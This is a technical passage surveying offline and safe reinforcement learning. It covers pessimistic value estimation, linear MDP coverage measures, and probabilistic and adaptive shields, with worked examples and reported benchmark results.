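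With small datasets, the shielded versions consistently did better than the unshielded ones, and the gains were generally larger in the worst runs than on average. The clearest case is Pacman, where the worst 1 percent of shielded runs had a higher return than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded versions tended to reach similar returns, so in these tasks the shield didn't prevent the agent from finding a nearly optimal policy.

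On Frozen Lake, the shielded algorithms learned policies from small datasets that avoided the holes but never reached the goal, and their return was just above 0. The unshielded policies also missed the goal, and they took unsafe actions. The graph probably accounts for much of the shielded policies' safety, since even before the agent has any data about some steps, the graph can show that they can't end in a hole.

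That also makes the comparison uneven. The shielded versions are given the transition graph and the unsafe states, whereas the unshielded ones have to infer danger from the data and the rewards. Because Galesloot and colleagues estimate the baseline from the dataset, they assign equal probabilities to all actions in any state missing from it. Unshielded SPIBB then acts at random in those states, which is likely to hurt its performance in a maze with more than 100,000 states. Sharma and colleagues found in experiments that SPIBB can do much worse with an estimated baseline than with the true one. Part of the shield's advantage may therefore come from compensating for this weakness.

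The Pacman result also provides little evidence about the theorem. Even if each state-action pair had only one transition, with δ divided among them, a pair with a possible collision would need about 80,000 trials without a collision to pass at θ = 0.01. In states where every action could end in a collision, the shield must have relied mostly on its fallback, which has no guarantee.

The evidence on safety is indirect. Unsafe states have negative rewards in all four tasks and safe states never do, so a policy with a negative return must sometimes enter an unsafe state. Galesloot and colleagues point out that the shielded algorithms' average return stayed above 0 in three of the tasks. In Random MDPs it started slightly below 0, which they attribute to the many actions there that carry a real risk of eventually ending in a trap. But a policy that usually reaches the goal and sometimes crashes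 can also have a positive return, so these averages don't show whether the violation probability stayed below θ.

### One threshold for small and large datasets

In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew. Galesloot and colleagues attribute this to the fixed θ. As the intervals narrow, the worst-case violation probabilities fall and more actions pass the shield. The shielded baseline, which partly acts at random, then takes risky actions more often.

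The same θ is stricter when there are fewer data. Suppose a problem has 800 transitions, θ is 0.2, and an action leads either to the target or to an unsafe state. After 150 trials the radius is about 0.18, so the shield allows the action only if its estimated violation probability is below about 2 percent. After 10,000 trials the radius is 0.02, and the shield allows the action even if the estimate is almost 18 percent. The wide intervals from small datasets add a safety margin that nobody chose, and this margin shrinks toward zero as data accumulate.

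A threshold strict enough for the large dataset would block nearly every action with the small one. With θ at 0.02, the same action would need more than 12,000 trials without a violation. Galesloot and colleagues chose values of θ that work well for small datasets, where the shield helps most, and used them for all sizes.

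## Judging untried actions by their features in linear models

Counting visits treats every state-action pair as a separate case, so a thousand trials of one action add nothing to what the agent knows about a nearly identical one. Neural networks share information between similar pairs, but it is hard to know how far to trust the result. Linear models share it through a simple formula, so an analyst can compute how much evidence the data contain about a pair that was never tried.

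### What a linear MDP assumes

A feature map φ describes each state-action pair by a list of k numbers. In a linear MDP, these features determine both the rewards and the transition probabilities:

r(s,a) = φ₁(s,a)·u₁ + … + φₖ(s,a)·uₖ

P(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)·ν₁(s′) + … + φₖ(s,a)·νₖ(s′)

The analyst knows φ but not the weights u or the functions ν. A finite table is the special case where every pair has its own feature.

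Whatever values the next states have, the expected reward plus the expected value of the next state is then also a weighted sum of the features. The agent only has to estimate k weights at each step, however many states there are. Jin and colleagues do this by regression inside pessimistic value iteration, and subtract the penalty

Γ(s,a) = β · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

Here φ is the feature list of the pair (s,a) as a column, and φᵀ is the same list as a row. The k-by-k matrix Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over all pairs recorded at that step, plus λ times the identity matrix. Λ measures how much data lies in each direction of feature space, and its inverse is small in directions with a lot of data. Jin and colleagues set λ to 1, which acts like one imaginary observation in each direction and ensures that the inverse exists. The factor β is on the order of k·H times the square root of a logarithm.

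For a finite table, this is the familiar penalty β/√(N(s,a) + 1).

### An untried corridor with familiar floors

Suppose each route in the robot's building leads over carpet with probability φ₁ and over tile with probability φ₂ = 1 − φ₁, and the reward depends only on the floor. Corridor C has a gate that opens onto carpet or tile with equal probability, so its features are (0.5, 0.5). The robot has never taken C, but at other junctions it has made 99 trips over carpet, with an average reward of 0.9, and 99 over tile, with an average of 0.7.

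Λ then has 100 in both diagonal entries, and C's penalty is

β · √( 0.25/100 + 0.25/100 ) ≈ 0.071β

This penalty is smaller than the 0.1β for an all-carpet route, because the estimate for C averages over two sets of trips. If the robot treated each corridor separately, C's penalty would be β and its value would be 0.

The regression estimates C's reward at 0.792, so C's lower confidence bound is above corridor A's reward of 0.5 whenever β is below about 4.1. With δ at 0.05, a standard confidence bound for regression gives a β of about 3.4. The robot therefore prefers C to A, although it has never tried C.

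The 198 trips would be much less informative if they had all gone through gated corridors like C. C's penalty would still be 0.071β, but the penalty for an all-carpet route would be 0.71β, because we could estimate the average of the two floors from those trips but not the difference between them.

### Coverage by direction

The comparator bound for pessimistic value iteration still applies, so the loss is at most twice the sum of these penalties along the best policy's trajectory. The data therefore don't need to contain the best policy's state-action pairs, as long as they cover the directions of its features. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, compare several ways to measure this. The usual one for linear MDPs is the relative condition number:

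C_φ = max over x of E*[ (xᵀφ)² ] / E_data[ (xᵀφ)² ]

Each x is a direction in feature space. The numerator averages over the pairs the best policy visits, and the denominator averages over the dataset's distribution.

C_φ never exceeds C*, because if no pair is more than C* times as common under the best policy as in the data, no weighted sum over pairs can grow by more than that factor. For a finite table, the two are equal. But if C is the robot's best option in the example above, C* is infinite because the data lack C, while C_φ is 1, its lowest possible value there.

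When the data cover the best policy's directions in this sense, Jin and colleagues show that the loss with n recorded episodes is at most on the order of k^1.5·H²/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so it can be useful even when states vary continuously.

Like C*, C_φ is a maximum, so one badly covered direction can determine it. *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs* (2023) uses averages instead. For a finite table, one of its coefficients is the average of d*(s,a)/μ(s,a), weighted by how often the best policy visits each pair. In the earlier example where a single rare pair raised C* to 100, this average is about 1.1.

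An analyst usually can't compute C* or C_φ, since both depend on the unknown best policy. Full coverage is easier to check in a linear model. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the recorded features only need to span every direction, which the analyst can verify from the dataset alone.

All of this assumes that someone has supplied the right features. Uehara and Sun also study the case where the agent has to learn them. Their algorithm uses a class of possible models. If that class contains the true model, the algorithm can find a policy nearly as good as any that the data cover in terms of the true features.

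### One worst case instead of many

Penalizing each state-action pair separately can be more pessimistic than the data justify. Suppose a robot is looking for a parcel that is on one of two floors. The data don't show which floor, and a lift stops at either with equal probability. If the robot assumes the worst about each floor separately, it values both floors at 0, and so values the lift at 0 too. But whichever floor the parcel is on, taking the lift finds it half the time.

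Xie and colleagues avoid this kind of excess by applying pessimism only once, at the starting state. They call their approach Bellman-consistent pessimism:

1. For each policy π, they collect all value functions in a chosen class that nearly satisfy the policy's Bellman equation on the dataset.
2. They take the lowest value that any of these functions assigns to π at the starting state.
3. They choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

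To decide whether a function f belongs in the collection, the algorithm measures how far f(s,a) is from the observed reward plus γ times f's value at the next state. Random outcomes cause some mismatch even for the true value function, so the algorithm subtracts the smallest mismatch that any function in the class could achieve against the same targets.

One advantage of Xie and colleagues' method is that it requires a weaker assumption than a linear MDP. It uses only value functions from a fixed class, so the class only has to contain the Bellman backup of each of its own members, a condition called completeness. Subtracting a square-root penalty from a linear function produces a nonlinear function, and the next regression is reliable only if the Bellman backup of that function is linear. A linear MDP guarantees this for every function.

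They also need less data in linear models. Their error is of order √(k/n), compared with √(k²/n) for Jin and colleagues, so with 100 features they need about a hundredth as much data. This comparison holds only when there are few actions. Jin and colleagues can remove the same factor of k by splitting the data into H parts, one for each step, but this leaves each step with only 1/H of the episodes.

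Coverage also becomes easier to achieve. Xie and colleagues compare how large violations of the Bellman equation can be on the comparator's pairs and on the recorded pairs. This ratio never exceeds the ratio of the two distributions, and it can be small even for a policy that visits very different pairs, as long as no function in the class has much larger violations there. Unlike Liu and colleagues' filter, the algorithm doesn't require the analyst to set a threshold for which pairs count as covered. Its guarantee uses whichever division into covered and uncovered pairs gives the best bound.

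The method takes a lot of computation because it has to evaluate every policy against that policy's own worst case. Xie and colleagues also give a practical version that improves one policy step by step, but its guarantee is weaker. Halving the error takes 32 times as much data in general and 8 times as much in linear models, compared with 4 times for the original method.

### A safe set computed from features

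In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) use the feature-based penalty to build a shield. They look for a probabilistic controlled invariant set, which is a set of safe states where, from every state, some policy keeps the agent inside the set for the next H steps with probability at least 1 − θ. A car could meet this requirement by staying parked, whereas Galesloot and colleagues' shield requires the agent to reach a target safely.

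To test a set Ω, they work backward, much like pessimistic value iteration with a safety probability in place of the return:

1. After the last step, a state has value 1 if it is in Ω and 0 otherwise.
2. At each earlier step, they fit the next state's value to the features by regression and subtract β·√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The result, ℓ(s,a), is a lower bound on the probability of staying in Ω if the agent takes a in s and acts suitably afterwards.
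3. A state in Ω gets the highest ℓ(s,a) of any action, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. States outside Ω get 0.

The algorithm starts with all safe states as Ω, removes every state whose value at the first step is below 1 − θ, and repeats the test on the smaller set until there are no more states to remove. The safe action map then lists, for each state and step, all actions with ℓ(s,a) ≥ 1 − θ. The shield allows these actions and replaces any others.

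This shield can admit an action that the agent has never tried. If none of the robot's trips over carpet and tile has a violation, the shield admits C at θ = 0.05 under the standard regression bound after about 2,860 trips over each floor. That is a lot of data, but Galesloot and colleagues' shield would never admit C. Hashimoto and colleagues also don't need the transition graph that Galesloot and colleagues use, but they do need a feature map and an initial safe set.

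When H is greater than 1, an allowed action is safe only if suitable actions follow it, as with Galesloot and colleagues' shield. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that freely combining allowed actions may break the guarantee. When H is 1, the map can serve directly as a shield, but the guarantee covers only one step at a time. With θ at 0.05, the chance of leaving the set within 100 steps could be as high as 99.4 percent.

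### Separate data for growing and certifying

The backward calculation is reliable for a set chosen in advance, but the search uses the data to choose the set, so it may keep states that look safe only by chance. Picking the action with the highest noisy estimate has the same problem.

Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use two independent datasets, a "grow" dataset to find a candidate set and a "certification" dataset to test it once. They accept the candidate only if every state in it passes, and then take the safe action map from the certification data. A candidate that isn't a valid invariant set passes with probability at most δ.

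This independence requires a lot of data, because each of the H backward steps needs its own dataset and each new candidate needs fresh certification data. The policy that collects the certification data can't depend on the grow dataset, the current learner or the current shield. The agent could use its initial shield during these runs, but not a later, improved one. The failure probabilities also add up over repeated updates, a problem that Hashimoto and colleagues leave to future work.

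Hashimoto and colleagues tested the shield on a version of MountainCar, a simulation in which a weak car has to swing back and forth to get up a hill. The car had to keep its position between −1.5 and 0.6 and its speed below 0.07 in either direction, and the goal began at position 0.5. The shield used 108 features and a grid of 200 positions by 30 velocities. They combined it with DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network, and with SARSA, which learns the values of the policy it is currently following.

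| Learner | Fully safe runs, no shield | Fully safe runs, shield | Runs that reached the goal, no shield | Runs that reached the goal, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

*A fully safe run has no unsafe step in 4,000 steps of training. Data from Hashimoto and colleagues.*

The improvement in safety is far too large to be due to chance, but the differences in reaching the goal could easily be. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that the shield held SARSA back because the car needs aggressive swings to build momentum, and these take it close to the edge of the safe region.

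The theorem doesn't explain this success. Hashimoto and colleagues set the size of the penalty with a tuning parameter that is separate from the confidence level in the theory. For continuous states, the theory also requires a correction for rounding each state to the grid. With these features and this grid, the correction would be larger than 5, even after rescaling the features to length 1 as the theory requires. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a shield that applied the full correction would certify no states.

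### When the linear assumption is false

Suppose the gate in corridor C jams, so that C's true reward is 0. The features describe only the floors, and all the recorded trips fit the linear model perfectly. As the robot makes more trips over carpet and tile, C's penalty shrinks toward 0 and its estimated reward approaches 0.8, so more data increases confidence in the wrong answer. A method based on counts would have kept C at 0.

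Xie and colleagues include such errors in their bound. If the class of value functions is slightly wrong, the loss contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data. With γ at 0.99 and good coverage, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 in the Bellman equation can add about 1 to the loss, out of a possible 100, ignoring constants. The analyst also has to know roughly how large the error is, because too strict a test in the first step can exclude the true value function. The lowest remaining value is then no longer a safe estimate.

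Small approximation errors can cause larger losses in offline learning than in other settings. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) studies the largest gap ε between the Bellman backup of a linear value function and its best linear approximation. With full coverage, the loss grows in proportion to ε. When the data cover only one comparator policy, the paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee better than a loss proportional to √ε. For ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01, a hundred times as large.

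Golowich and Moitra's example has two feature directions, and the data show rewards in only one of them. Two actions look almost equal in that direction, at 1 + ε/2 and 1 − ε/2. In the other direction, one action earns 1 more and the other 1 less. A comparator that chooses between them at random earns about 1 on average. An agent that always takes the action with the slightly higher score may get almost nothing, because an error of size ε determines which action scores higher. Choosing at random would solve this problem, but Golowich and Moitra add other states where doing so lowers the reward. Their comparator isn't the best policy, and they leave open whether the loss could be proportional to ε when the comparator is the best policy.

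If the linear assumption is false, the shield's ℓ(s,a) may not be a lower bound. After enough clean trips over carpet and tile, the shield would admit C even if C's gate opened onto a stairwell. Certification protects against a lucky dataset but not against this error, because it fits the same features to the new data.

The assumption can't hold exactly in the MountainCar experiment either. The car's motion is deterministic, so infinitely many states each lead to a different next state, and 108 features can't represent all these transitions. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the linear model as a compromise rather than an exact description of the physical system. The shield still prevented every violation in 60 runs, so an approximate model was good enough for this small problem. However, the certificate doesn't include an estimate of how inaccurate the model can be before the shield allows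 a dangerous action.

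## A shield that determines which data it receives

Hashimoto and colleagues collect their certification data with a policy that doesn't depend on the current shield. An agent that learns by trial and error behind a shield usually has no separate source of data, because it only gets data on the actions it takes. Offline pessimism may undervalue a rare action, but it doesn't change the dataset, and anyone who later adds trials of that action can correct the mistake. If a shield blocks the action during learning, those trials don't happen, so the count N(s,a) stops growing, the interval stays wide, and the shield keeps blocking the action.

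Suppose the robot at the junction now makes its choice repeatedly, starting with no trips through corridor B. The shield computed from a fixed dataset required 738 clean trips through B before it allowed that corridor. If the same shield controls every choice, the robot never makes those trips and loses 0.5 in every episode.

### The update loop

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues study a shield that changes as the agent learns. The analyst again knows the transition graph and the unsafe states but not the probabilities. Every episode begins in the same initial state, so the agent can't jump to a distant state to test an action there. The loop works as follows:

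1. The algorithm starts with an empty database and computes a first shield from it.
2. At each step, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value among those the shield allows. With probability ε, it takes a random action instead.
3. The algorithm adds the outcome to the database and updates the agent's values by Q-learning.
4. Every u episodes, it recomputes all the intervals from the whole database and builds a new shield from them.

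The shield is built from an interval MDP, as in Galesloot and colleagues' offline method, but it only checks whether the agent can stay in safe states for the next h steps. The defaults are θ = 0.05, h = 100, u = 1,000 and ε = 0.05. If no action passes in a state, the shield uses a fallback with margin κ = 0.01.

The loop has three conflicting goals: a safe final policy, a high reward and few violations during training. Avoiding violations during training means avoiding uncertain actions, and one of those may be part of a faster or safer route.

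### Robust and optimistic shields

Suppose the intervals put an action's violation probability between 10 and 30 percent, and the threshold is 20 percent. A robust shield blocks the action because the worst case is too dangerous, while an optimistic shield allows it because the best case is acceptable. (Heck and colleagues use "optimistic" and "pessimistic" for something else, namely what a shield assumes about the agent's behavior on paths that it did not take.)

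An optimistic shield allows both B and the untried corridor C from the start, and blocks a corridor only when the data show it is too dangerous. With the Hoeffding radius from earlier sections and an update after every trip, it would block C after three trips if each ended in a violation. If C's violation probability were 20 percent, blocking it would take about 80 trips, of which about 16 would end in violations. The robust shield avoids all of these violations, but it also never receives the data that would show B is safe.

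With no data, though, the fallback allows nearly every action, as it does in the offline shield. This changes once one action has a little data. By default, Brorholt and colleagues use the intervals of Suilen, Parker and colleagues, which need less data than Hoeffding's. If A were closed, a single clean trip through B would raise B's worst-case probability of safety to about 17 percent, compared with almost 0 for C. This gap far exceeds κ, so the shield would block C from the next update on, even though one trip is very little evidence that B is safe.

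A shield can have this effect without using intervals. Brorholt and colleagues also test a shield that uses single estimates, calculated after adding nine imaginary observations of every possible outcome. If an untried action can end in only two ways, one of them unsafe, its estimated violation probability is 50 percent. At θ = 0.05, the shield wouldn't allow the action until it had been tried 162 times without a violation, compared with 95 times for the default intervals. In a recorded run in which an ant had to walk around a predator, the agent with this shield almost never left the area around its starting point.

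### Random actions that ignore the shield

Brorholt and colleagues found that the loop could fail in practice if all exploration stayed within the shield. They therefore draw the random actions in step 2 from all actions, including blocked ones. This can provide data about a blocked action, and the shield can then allow it if the results are good.

In each episode, the robot has a 1 in 60 chance of picking any given corridor at random. With the default intervals, B needs 95 clean trips, which takes about 5,700 episodes on average. With Hoeffding's inequality, it needs 738, or about 44,000 episodes. The robot also takes C as often as B during this time. If C always ended in a stairwell, the 5,700 episodes would include about 95 violations.

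That is a violation in fewer than 2 percent of episodes, but the robot makes only one choice per episode. An agent that takes 100 steps makes five random choices on average. If one of four actions were fatal at every step, as on a path along a cliff, about 72 percent of such episodes would end in a violation, even if the shield blocked every fatal action among the choices that go through it. The threshold θ therefore doesn't limit the risk during training, because it doesn't apply to the random choices, which bypass the shield.

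Brorholt and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing this rule with one that draws random actions only from the allowed ones. Under the restricted rule, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions once the shield had found an acceptable route. This made little difference in some environments, because the first route was good enough. In two others, antlion and gravity, it kept the agent from finding better routes. The comparison covers only the final policies, so it doesn't show how many extra violations the unrestricted random actions caused during training.

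The random choices are also inefficient. A third of the robot's random choices send it to corridor A, which it already knows exactly. Brorholt and colleagues suggest favoring actions with little data instead, or starting with an optimistic shield and making it stricter over time, but they leave both ideas to future work.

### Results in five environments

Brorholt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments with between 202 and 2,000 states. They ran each of 21 configurations 100 times and compared them with an unshielded agent and with a shield computed from the true transition probabilities.

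The loss from missing data is clearest in the gravity environment, where the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. The closer the agent gets, the more likely the well is to drag it in, and later checkpoints are riskier than earlier ones.

| Agent in gravity | Average reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Default robust shield | 8.27 | about 4% |
| Shield with the true model | 19.86 | 4.5% |
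| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |

*Results for the final policies, averaged over 100 runs. Data from Brorholt and colleagues.*

The agent without a shield crashed in nearly every episode, despite a strong penalty for violations during training. The two shields' policies were about equally safe, but the robust shield's policy earned less than half as much reward, so most of the lost reward brought no gain in safety. Blocked exploration may not account for all of the loss, because a new shield also disrupts learning. In gravity and two other environments, rewards fell temporarily after shield updates because the agent had to adapt to a different set of allowed actions.

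The result also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. With a horizon of 50 steps instead of 100, the robust shield's policy in gravity earned 19.36, but 13.2 percent of its episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 200 steps, it earned 1.24, and 1.5 percent were unsafe. A longer horizon lets the shield account for later dangers, but more actions fail the test because worst-case assumptions add up over more steps.

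The way the data accumulated fits this explanation. The estimated transition probabilities improved most at the first update, after 1,000 episodes. Later episodes mostly added data on transitions that the agent already used, so the average error over the whole model barely changed. In antlion, where the ant circles the predator, the recorded runs with robust shields followed a few narrow paths, while the shield with the true model let the agent explore more widely around its route. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the goal isn't an accurate model of every transition, since learning about dangerous places means visiting them. But performance suffers when the poorly known region contains a better route.

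Excluding unfamiliar actions did no harm in crossroads, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one. With the default shield, the agent always took the safe road and earned a reward of 5.12. The other road gave a reward of 9.57 but ended in a violation 40.1 percent of the time, so blocking it was correct with θ at 0.05.

### When the familiar route is the dangerous one

In the aircraft environment, the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The default robust shield produced a policy with a violation probability of 8.3 percent, well above the 5 percent threshold. Brorholt and colleagues report that the robust shields did not produce the safest policies here. The agent finds an imperfect route early on. Because it has data on that route, the route looks safer than alternatives it has hardly tried, so the shield keeps the agent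 on it.

The fallback makes this possible. Suppose a familiar route has a true violation probability of 8 percent and an interval from 6 to 10 percent. An untried route has a true probability of 2 percent, but its interval runs from almost 0 to almost 100 percent. At θ = 0.05, neither route passes in the worst case, so the fallback compares their upper bounds and allows only the familiar route. Each further trip narrows that route's interval, while the untried route's interval stays the same. An optimistic shield would instead allow the untried route, whose best case is almost 0, and block the familiar one, whose best case of 6 percent exceeds θ.

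In this environment the shield relied mostly on its fallback, so the theorem for shields computed from a fixed dataset wouldn't have applied even with Hoeffding intervals. The other plane's random movements also take more data to learn than the fixed obstacles in the other environments.

The timing of the updates affects which routes become familiar. The table below gives the average reward and the share of unsafe episodes for three values of u.

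| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74, 9.7% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71, 5.4% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Gravity | −2.32, 0.0% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

*Data from Brorholt and colleagues.*

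Frequent updates let the shield use new evidence sooner, but in aircraft and antlion, the policies were less safe with updates every 250 episodes than with updates every 2,000. In antlion and gravity, they also earned much less reward. This is probably because the first shield, computed without data, blocks little, so a longer wait gives the agent more time to try different routes before the shield begins to favor routes it has data on. In sinkholes, where the agent looks for distant goals among holes, policies earned more reward with the shorter delay. Brorholt and colleagues conclude only that no single delay is best everywhere.

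### Trusting what no one has observed

Some methods build a shield without knowing the transition graph, so they must also decide what to assume about an action whose possible outcomes are unknown. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn the model from recorded sequences of actions and outcomes. They start with a tree in which every recorded history leads to its own state, then merge states that appear to behave alike.

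This model has no transition for an action that the agent has never tried in a state. The standard construction of a shield would block the action, because it allows only actions with a transition that keeps the agent safe. Waga and colleagues instead send the action to an extra state that counts as safe, the reverse of MOReL's halting state. Dynamic shielding therefore treats unobserved behavior as safe, and the agent can go on collecting data.

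This trust has an exception when the algorithm merges two states. A violation in one then also counts against the same action in the other, even if the agent has never tried it there, so the shield can prevent a violation there before it has seen one. But the merge may be wrong, especially early on, when there are few recordings to tell the states apart. The original merging algorithm combines states unless a recorded outcome contradicts the merge. Waga and colleagues also require the two states to share a sufficiently long sequence of recorded behavior. If two states are still wrongly merged, the shield may block a safe action and prevent the trial that would expose the mistake.

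Waga and colleagues tested the method on seven benchmarks, with 30 runs each. It had the fewest training episodes with undesired behavior on all seven and the highest final reward on five. On a car-racing task, it reduced such episodes by about 77 percent compared with learning without a shield. It did worse on a task where a robot has to reach a goal without touching the walls or another robot that moves randomly. The number of undesired episodes fell from 6,996 to 5,623, but the average final reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07, and the share of safe test episodes fell from 80 to 73 percent. They think the shield probably blocked useful exploration because it generalized too broadly from bad outcomes.

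The same experiments included a more pessimistic method called safe padding, which counts a state as unsafe if even one of its actions could cause a violation. Often no action leads to a state it considers safe, and the agent then explores as if it had no shield. Waga and colleagues give this as one reason safe padding prevented fewer violations than their own method.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) also learn a model from recorded sequences, but theirs includes transition probabilities. During training, they treat an untried action as one that leaves the agent in its current state. The model then predicts no danger from the action itself, so the shield allows it. But random exploration is limited to actions the shield allows, so the agent does not try a blocked action again.

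Early bad luck can then have a lasting effect. An action with a true violation probability of 2 percent has an 18 percent chance of at least one violation in its first ten trials. If that happened, a shield that used the observed frequency as its estimate would put the risk at 10 percent or more and block the action at θ = 0.05. If the agent could explore only the actions the shield allowed, it would have no way to correct that estimate.

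For the final shield, Tappler and colleagues propose the opposite assumption, that an untried action leads to a state that violates the specification. The shield thus treats untried actions as safe while the agent is learning and as unsafe afterwards. By then, blocking an action no longer deprives the agent of data, but it can still exclude a good action that the agent never tried.

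## When each kind of pessimism is harmless and when it discards good behavior

Pessimistic learners and shields can use the same calculation. Let 𝒫(s,a) be the set of transition distributions that the data leave plausible for a pair. Over a fixed number of steps, both can work backward with

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

V(s) = max over a of Q(s,a)

A learner uses the actual rewards, so V is a worst-case estimate of the return. A shield sets the rewards to 0 and gives target states a value of 1 and unsafe states a value of 0, so V is the worst-case probability of arriving safely. (If the task is only to stay safe, every safe state has a value of 1 after the last step.)

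The learner takes the action with the highest Q, while the shield allows every action whose Q is above 1 − θ. Lowering every action's value by the same amount doesn't change the learner's choice, but it can make the shield block every action, so shields need a fallback that learners don't. Galesloot and colleagues use a fallback that allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe, which is essentially the learner's rule with some tolerance.

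### Counting risk per state or from a budget

A per-state shield applies the threshold θ separately in each state. Suppose an agent faces ten successive decisions, each between a safe action and a more rewarding one that causes a violation 1 percent of the time. With θ at 0.05, the shield allows the risky action every time, because 1 percent is below the threshold and the agent could take only safe actions afterwards. An agent that takes all ten risks has a 9.6 percent chance of at least one violation. Galesloot and colleagues accept this because ignoring past risk keeps the computation tractable.

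*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks a violation budget, the part of the accepted violation probability that remains. The budget starts at θ. At each step, the agent chooses an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst plausible transition probabilities, is no larger than the current one. Each state's budget must be at least the worst-case violation probability of the safest policy from that state, so an unsafe state always has a budget of 1.

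In the example, the budget falls from 5 percent to 4.0, 3.1, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1 percent over the first five risks. Too little then remains for the agent to take a sixth risk with certainty, but the shield still lets it take the risky action about one time in ten, because the shield restricts the probabilities of actions and not just the actions themselves.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows stays within θ under every model in the sets. They also prove that the shield allows every such policy if it uses the safest policy's exact worst-case risk.

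### When a shield leaves a comparator policy alone

A shield does not harm a comparator policy if it never changes that policy's choices. We can work out when this happens from the definitions of the two shields, assuming that the sets contain the true model and that an episode has at most H steps.

For each pair, let Δ(s,a) be the diameter of its set, meaning the largest total variation distance between any two distributions in it. A well-sampled pair has a small diameter. An untried pair has a diameter of about 1 if the transition graph permits several next states, and 0 if it permits only one.

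Let Vₕ(s) be the comparator's true probability of a violation from state s at step h onward, and let Wₕ(s) be the same probability under the worst distributions in the sets. The argument is a version of the simulation lemma, a standard result on how a policy's value changes when the model changes:

1. After the comparator takes action a in state s, its worst-case violation probability is Σ P̃(s′)·Wₕ₊₁(s′), where P̃ is the worst distribution in the set. Its true violation probability is Σ P(s′)·Vₕ₊₁(s′).
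2. The difference between the two is Σ (P̃(s′) − P(s′))·Wₕ₊₁(s′) + Σ P(s′)·(Wₕ₊₁(s′) − Vₕ₊₁(s′)).
3. The first sum is at most Δ(s,a), because W lies between 0 and 1 and the set contains both P̃ and P.
4. The second sum is the same kind of difference one step later, averaged over the true transitions. Repeating the argument up to the last step gives

W₁(s₁) ≤ V₁(s₁) + E[ Δ(s₁,a₁) + Δ(s₂,a₂) + … + Δ(s_H,a_H) ]

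We call this expectation, taken over the comparator's trajectories in the real environment, the comparator's total uncertainty, U. A budget shield allows the comparator if U is at most the comparator's safety margin, θ − V₁(s₁), where V₁(s₁) is its true violation probability.

With a per-state shield, the comparator's true violation probability plus the expected sum of diameters, both counted from the current state onward, must be below θ in every state the comparator can reach, however rarely it gets there. But the comparator doesn't have to make up for risks it has already taken.

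Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Step 3 uses the full diameter even when all possible next states are equally safe and not knowing which one will follow does no harm. On slippery ice, a shield may therefore perform just as well if a step that can't end in a hole has never been tried.

U also limits how much return a pessimistic learner can lose relative to the comparator. Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, and the learner picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. By the same steps, the comparator's worst-case return is at most H·U below its true return. The learned policy's true return is at least its own worst-case return, which is at least the comparator's worst-case return. The learned policy's true return is therefore at most H·U below the comparator's true return. This is another form of the comparator bound for pessimistic value iteration.

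Neither Galesloot and colleagues nor Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state when pessimism leaves a comparator policy unaffected. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a near-optimality theorem, but it uses the largest model error over all state-action pairs, regardless of which pairs the comparator visits. If even one untried pair has two possible next states, that error is at least 0.5. With θ at 0.05, the theorem then allows a loss of at least 90 percent of the range of returns.

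The closest published result is about return instead of safety. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) bounds the loss in return relative to the best policy. The bound is based on the model's error at each state-action pair, weighted by how often the best policy and the baseline policy visit that pair in the true environment. The baseline appears in the bound because the method looks for the largest guaranteed improvement over it.

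### What a safety margin costs in data

At the junction, corridor B's safety margin is 0.05, a tenth of its 0.5 lead in reward over corridor A. By Hoeffding's inequality, the robot therefore needs 738 clean trips to clear B as safe, compared with eight to prefer it to A.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals, which they compute from the exact probabilities of each possible number of violations. After N clean trips, the upper end is

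1 − 0.025^(1/N)

With a clean record, the upper end falls below 0.05 after 72 trips. It shrinks roughly as 1/N instead of 1/√N, so a margin ten times smaller takes only about ten times as much data.

| What the robot wants to establish | Margin | Trips, Hoeffding | Trips, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| B has a higher reward than A | 0.5 | 8 | 6 |
| B meets θ, with no recorded violations | 0.05 | 738 | 72 |
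| B meets θ, with violations on 4% of recorded trips | 0.01 | about 18,400 | about 1,850 |
| Ten corridors like B in a row meet θ, with no recorded violations | 0.05 in total | about 70,500 each | 720 each |

*Each interval has δ = 0.05. The first row assumes that every reward is 0 or 1.*
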